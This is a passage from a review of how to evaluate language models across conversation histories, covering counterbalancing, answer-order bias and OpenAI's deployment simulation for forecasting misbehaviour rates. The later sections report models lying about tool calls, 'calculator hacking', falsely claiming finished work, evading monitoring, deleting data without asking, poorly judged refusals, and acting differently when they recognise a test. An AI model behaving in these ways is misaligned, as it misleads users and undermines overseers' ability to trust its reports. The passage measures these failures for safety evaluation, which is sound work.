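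A judge's strictness can vary considerably between conversations. Li and Ding estimated it for each judge in each conversation, using the same 30 proposals every time. For GPT-5.4-mini, a conversation one standard deviation stricter than average would lower a 70% chance of acceptance to about 44%. Thirty verdicts from one conversation are therefore not 30 independent observations. To calculate confidence intervals, Li and Ding resample whole conversations, which keeps each conversation's verdicts together. With a Williams design, the tester should resample complete squares, because resampling single conversations would destroy the balance.

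### When counterbalancing gives the wrong answer

Counterbalancing removes carryover from a comparison only if carryover affects both questions equally. *Carryover Effects*, a statistics lesson, gives an example with two conditions in which each score rises by 2 when its condition comes second. In the last two rows below, B's score rises by 6 instead.

| Carryover | Condition | Score when first | Score when second | Average |
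|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| | B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Unequal | A | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| | B | 5 | 11 | 8 |

A is 3 points ahead of B when each comes first. Averaged over both orders, the lead is still 3 points with equal carryover, but it falls to 1 point with unequal carryover. In general, if coming second changes A's score by $c_A$ and B's by $c_B$, the average lead is wrong by $(c_A - c_B)/2$.

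Language models can show extreme differences of this kind. In one pair of questions that Kang put to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, being asked second instead of first changed the probability of a yes by 0.1 percentage points for one question and 73.1 points for the other. Averaging the two orders would shift the gap between the two questions' probabilities of a yes by 36.5 points compared with asking each one first.

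Many methodologists therefore advise against counterbalancing when they expect unequal carryover. *The influence of error detection and error significance* follows this advice by always putting the task without ratings first, because the researchers expected people who had once rated their own accuracy to keep monitoring it. With this fixed order, any effect of the ratings could also be an effect of time. Testers of language models can avoid this problem by using separate conversations, which remove the carryover. A tester who has already run a balanced design can compare the scores from first position, which no earlier question has influenced.

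A balanced average may also include conversations that don't occur in practice. In a shop's support chat, customers ask about a product, then order it, and sometimes ask for a refund later. A Williams design would put the refund request before the order in about half of its conversations. Averaging over all sequences is useful for comparing models under varied conditions, but estimating the average in deployment requires histories in the same proportions as they occur there.

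Counterbalancing can average away an effect that the tester needs to know about. For example, one harmless question might make a model much more likely to comply with a dangerous request right after it. The tester should therefore publish the results for individual histories as well as the average.

Li and Ding describe how averages can also mislead when comparing groups of items. They define an item's quality in log-odds and simulate two groups of 15 items that have the same average quality, but quality varies much more in one group. A test on the simple acceptance rates gave false positives in 18.1% of simulations with 30 conversations and 54.9% with 150, instead of the intended 5%.

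Two sets of items can have the same average log-odds of acceptance but different average acceptance rates. Two items with log-odds of −1 each have an acceptance rate of 27%, while two with log-odds of −3 and 1 have rates of 5% and 73%, which average 39%. This difference would occur even without carryover, and randomising the order does not prevent it. Whether it is an error depends on the estimand. A company that wants to know how many items the judge will accept should use the rates, while a researcher interested in average quality on the log-odds scale needs the regression.

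### Answer options and labels

Balancing the order of questions does not balance the order of the answer options within each question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that the models strongly tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When they averaged over different orders of the options, many of the models' answers were split almost evenly among the options. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the size of the distortion explains why later studies vary the order of the options.

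For a question with two options, the tester can run every history with both assignments of labels, which doubles the number of runs. Kang did this and averaged the two results with equal weight. The average can still mislead when the labels strongly affect the result. For the 1997 survey pair, the order measure $q$ was −56 points with one labelling and +92 with the other, so the average is +18, which neither labelling produced. Testers should therefore publish both results.

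*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question's options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders to models including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every request was independent, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each label moved with its option, so the design measures the effect of position but not whether a model prefers certain labels.

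### How often evaluations use these designs

Published evaluations that balance their histories are rare, though nobody seems to have counted them. Random question orders are the most common form, as in the personality tests by Sandhan and colleagues and by Tosato and colleagues. Formal counterbalancing often applies to the contents of a single prompt. For example, *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to order ten approaches to psychotherapy in its prompts. It used the same ten orders for all 16 models and 15 patient descriptions, so order could not explain differences between models.

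The clearest example with conversation turns is the work by Qing and colleagues on models that answer questions about images. They observe that most benchmarks for such models are single-turn, although training often puts several questions about one image into a conversation. They arrange these questions in a Williams design and report each model's average accuracy over all orders, along with a strict accuracy that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order. The figures below are averages over four datasets, on plants, pathology, coral reefs and Taiwanese culture.

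| Model | Single-turn | One conversation per image | Average over balanced orders | Correct in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.7% | 46.8% | 45.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.5% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 38.5% |

Average accuracy differed by only about 3 points between the formats, and history slightly improved it. But both models answered many questions correctly in some orders and incorrectly in at least one other. This is further evidence that individual answers can change even when the average is stable.

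Strict accuracy falls as the number of orders grows, even when history has no effect. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently of history, would pass all four orders of a four-question set 81% of the time and all eight orders of an eight-question set 66% of the time. Strict accuracy therefore can't be compared across datasets with different numbers of questions per image. Qing and colleagues also warn against using the design when turns depend on each other. The two models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

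### What a multi-turn score should come with

Medicine has a reporting standard for this kind of study. The *CONSORT checklist of information to include when reporting randomised crossover trials* includes the number and length of the periods, any washout (a pause that lets the previous treatment wear off) and how the researchers considered carryover. Crossover trials have not always reported such details clearly. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, a review of published trials, found large differences in what they reported.

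Tests of language models need more detail, because small changes in the input can alter the result. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, criticise much early psychological testing of models as poorly documented and hard to reproduce. Their software keeps the models, prompts and questionnaire in one configuration file that others can run again. For a score from conversations with several turns, a reader needs at least the following:

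| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The histories over which the score averages, and why |
| Model | Exact version, date, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Context | System prompt, chat template, and any shortening of the history or removal of earlier reasoning |
| Earlier replies | Whether the tested model, another model or the experimenter wrote them |
| Orders | The orders of questions and options, how the tester assigned them, and the random seed |
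| Numbers | Questions, histories, samples per history, and conversations left out |
| Scoring | The scoring rule or judge, and how much of the conversation the judge received |
| Results | The empty-history score, scores by position and by type of history, and the spread between histories |
| Uncertainty | A standard error that treats answers from the same conversation as related |

Testers might report that a model solved 72% of 200 problems on average after 100 different histories, with ten samples of each problem per history and a standard error of 2 points, compared with 81% in empty conversations. If they add that the rate was below 50% after 12 of the histories, and publish those 12, other testers can find out what those histories have in common.

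## Estimating deployed behaviour from real conversations

Random assignment makes a comparison between histories fair, but estimating a model's average behaviour in deployment requires histories in the same proportions as in real use. The obvious source is records of real conversations. Developers have these for models they have released, but not for a new model that nobody outside the company has talked to yet.

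Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid this problem by reusing the previous model's conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They use this method, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

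### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 while people are still using GPT-5.2. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep the conversation up to and including each message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
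4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, measure its rate in the new replies, and freeze that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r_c(X)$ for the rate in $X$'s own deployment. They forecast $r_c(5.4)$ using $r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$. Whenever the sampled message is not the first in its conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, so the history is an off-policy prefix for GPT-5.4.

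Sampling messages gives a different average from sampling conversations. If 90 conversations have one user message each and 10 have 50 each, the long ones make up 10% of conversations but 500 of the 590 messages, or 85%. A rate per message therefore depends mostly on long conversations, even in a product where most people ask only one question.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the output of a software tool.

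### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a developer most wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI's existing method used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

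Those percentages are 12 out of 13 and 7 out of 13. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were on extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation was probably the better guide, but how much better is uncertain. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes.

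Simulated rates were also close to real ones in most cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

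That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

### No overall gain over assuming no change

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this naive forecast. It did not (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

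| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3. The scoring rule penalises a forecast more when it makes the observed count less probable, so common behaviours with large errors dominate the average. The gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

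The simulation beat the naive forecast, which assumes no change, for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly because of how the behaviours are grouped, since a forecast of no change will do well on behaviours that changed little. Developers also can't choose to trust the simulation only for the behaviours that will change, because they don't know before release which those are. But the simulation can predict a change, which the naive forecast never can. It would have shown OpenAI that lying about tools was about to triple.

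The forecasts also did not all predate the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, which improved the results of both. The simulation still gave better estimates of disallowed content than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the team no longer counts this as a confirmed prediction.

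The audit for unknown problems has had one success. It found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulated deployment of that model. The team ran this audit after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### What the old histories contribute to the error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations with the old model differ from those they will have with the new one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in the product. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by simulating GPT-5.4 on those as well:

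$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right compares the same model in the same simulation on two sets of histories, so it gives the error from the histories. The second compares simulated and real behaviour on histories from the same deployment, so it gives the error from the simulation. These errors can offset each other. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, simulation on the model's own histories gives 20, and simulation on the old histories gives 30. The old histories inflate the rate by a factor of 1.5 and the simulation halves it, so the forecast is only a quarter too low.

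For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and the error for calculator hacking seems to be one of them. With a perfect simulation, the old histories would have put the estimate for any behaviour off by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is encouraging for reusing recorded conversations, since Huang and colleagues had found that replies written by another model can change a test's conclusion.

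The factor of 2.5 may not be a general limit. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so GPT-5.4 may continue GPT-5.2's replies more naturally than those of another company's model. Some sampled messages open a conversation, so they have no earlier replies that could distort the estimate. Between the two periods, both the source of the replies and what users asked changed, and the effect of one change could hide the effect of the other. A factor of 2.5 is also large compared with the changes a developer wants to detect, since nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

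Using newer conversations may reduce this part of the error. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks, so not all of the variation comes from users. The team still suspects that it should have used only the most recent conversations instead of those from the previous model's whole period.

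### Simulating the tools

Williams and colleagues think the simulation errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool use is harder to simulate, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and its next step depends on what those calls return. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

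The team therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they gave another model one real and one simulated continuation and had it pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

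### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A second advantage of real histories over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or doing homework.

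A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it answers. The team therefore also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
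| States in its reasoning that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

It is less clear how much this recognition distorts test results, and studies disagree even on the direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models engage in more covert harmful behaviour when researchers remove their awareness of being tested and less when researchers add it, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite for agents that run into a warning or restriction during a long task. All six models studied made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations.

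Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the model was told. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, raising the success rate when the stated purpose was correct and lowering it when it was wrong. A model that infers the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test for a reason that would never arise in use. Because the distortion can raise or lower scores, testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment, and it is safer to use histories that the model doesn't take for a test.

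### WildChat as a public substitute

Only the developer has the real conversations. To test how well outsiders could do without them, the OpenAI team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations released. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

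Estimates from WildChat had a mean error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%. This is a modest success, but the conversations were two to three years old and their replies came from much older models. When given these conversations, GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although nothing in the old replies could have suggested it.

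The companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds two more models and gives a better idea of the spread of prediction errors. Covering 95% of the predictions takes a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction. With that margin, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 covers rates from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. This is precise enough to separate rare failures from common ones, but not to show whether a product meets a fixed limit.

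Sheahan and Carroll report that estimates from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours as for the others. These six, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, mostly occur when a model works with tools or on long tasks. The exact figure is hard to interpret because it can't come from the same kind of average as the mean error of 3.6 they give for all eight forms of misalignment, which include these six. A few extreme errors may account for the 37.

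The collection also has few long conversations. In about 67% of the conversations sampled, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The collection therefore provides little evidence about effects that build up over many turns, such as models gradually abandoning correct answers under pressure.

A public source of real agent sessions may be emerging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. These rates describe the agents people were using at the time. To forecast a new agent's behaviour from the same sessions, a tester would have to simulate the tools.

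### An unexpected agreement with synthetic conversations

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had the models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented multi-turn conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious failures. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

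This is surprising because the two sets of conversations have so little in common. Sheahan and Carroll consider two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well under extreme provocation, in which case behaviour after short, ordinary histories is a good guide to behaviour after long, hostile ones. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, which WildChat also brings out. The agreement would then reveal little about the serious failures that Petri was built to find.

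A third possibility is that both rankings mostly reflect release dates. Scores on both tests followed a similar trend over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will both rank newer models above older ones. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative. The match is also slightly uncertain because the published Petri chart doesn't label every model, and Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the names from release dates. An OpenAI model did the judging for WildChat. Using OpenAI's o3 as a second judge changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but both judges may share a preference for the company's models.

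This is still the most favourable evidence from leading models that rankings hold when the conversation history changes. As with the stable country rankings in the survey experiments, we can infer little from it about two models with nearly equal scores.

### Reweighting by length of history

A tester whose sample has too few long conversations can correct for this if the target product's proportions are known. The method is to divide the sample into strata (groups), estimate the score in each, and average the results with the target's shares $w_k$ as weights:

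$$\hat{S} = \sum_k w_k\,\bar{y}_k.$$

In this example, the 67% comes from the WildChat sample and the other numbers are invented.

| User messages in the conversation | Share of sample | Share in the product | Failures per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 67% | 40% | 2 |
| 3 to 9 | 25% | 35% | 5 |
| 10 or more | 8% | 25% | 20 |

The simple average over the sample is 0.67 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.08 × 20 = 4.2 failures per 1,000 replies. Weighted by the product's shares, the average is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 7.6, so the simple average underestimates the failure rate by almost half.

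The correction makes the estimate less precise. With one reply from each conversation, $n_k$ conversations in a stratum and a failure rate of $p_k$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

For 10,000 conversations, the weighted average has a standard error of 1.35 per 1,000, about twice the simple average's 0.65. Most of this error comes from the longest conversations, which supply only 800 replies but carry a quarter of the weight. A tester who can choose which conversations to sample should therefore include more long ones. Drawing about 2,300 short, 3,200 medium and 4,500 long conversations would reduce the standard error to 0.78 per 1,000 without increasing the total number of conversations.

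Reweighting by length works only if the sampled conversations in each stratum resemble the product's conversations of the same length. Length is a rough proxy for the other properties that affect behaviour. If the long conversations in the sample are friendly chats, but those in the product are debugging sessions with 40 failures per 1,000 replies, the true average is 12.6 failures per 1,000 and the reweighted estimate of 7.6 is still far too low. Also stratifying by topic, language or tool use helps until some strata are nearly empty. Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum with no sampled conversations, such as day-long agent sessions when the sample contains only chats.

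### Use in later system cards

OpenAI still uses the method in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it had GPT-5.5 continue recent GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated, for example, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would violate the harassment policy before any further safeguards. OpenAI warned that such estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

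The GPT-5.6 system card, from July 2026, shows how difficult the last step can be. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the real rates. The simulation itself still had a median error of a factor of 1.5. To reduce the effect of this error, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations and compared the results, so that any bias affecting both models equally would cancel out. It used the comparison to forecast changes between the models, including a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed the work.

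For internal coding work, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again includes a forecast for internal coding work, but has no separate section forecasting misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT.

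### What recorded conversations cannot supply

The simulation ends after one reply, so it leaves out how users would respond, as the earlier replay experiments did. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is plausible when the two models are similar, but it might not hold for a model that changes how people talk to it.

Very rare failures are hard to measure for a different reason, which is that the sample is too small. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. An unknown kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that, because it first has to be found in the audit. The team assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times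 in 700,000 conversations. To be nearly certain of occurring ten times, a behaviour has to average 20 occurrences in a sample of that size, or about one in 35,000 conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling more heavily where failures are likely, and then reweighting, could lower these limits. This requires some idea of where the failures are, and it doesn't help with uses that don't exist yet. When a new model can do work that the old one couldn't, people will give it tasks that appear in no earlier conversation, and those may be where it can do the most harm.

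Even the developer's records are incomplete. The ChatGPT study left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer matters most. Several of the graders also need to read the model's reasoning to detect dishonesty, so the measured rates would become less reliable if future models reasoned less openly.

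Memory across conversations also makes deployed behaviour harder to estimate, because stored notes about a user may affect the replies, as the experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests. A simulation can restore the notes that the old model saved, if the developer has kept them, but not the notes that the new model would have written over weeks of conversations that have not yet happened.
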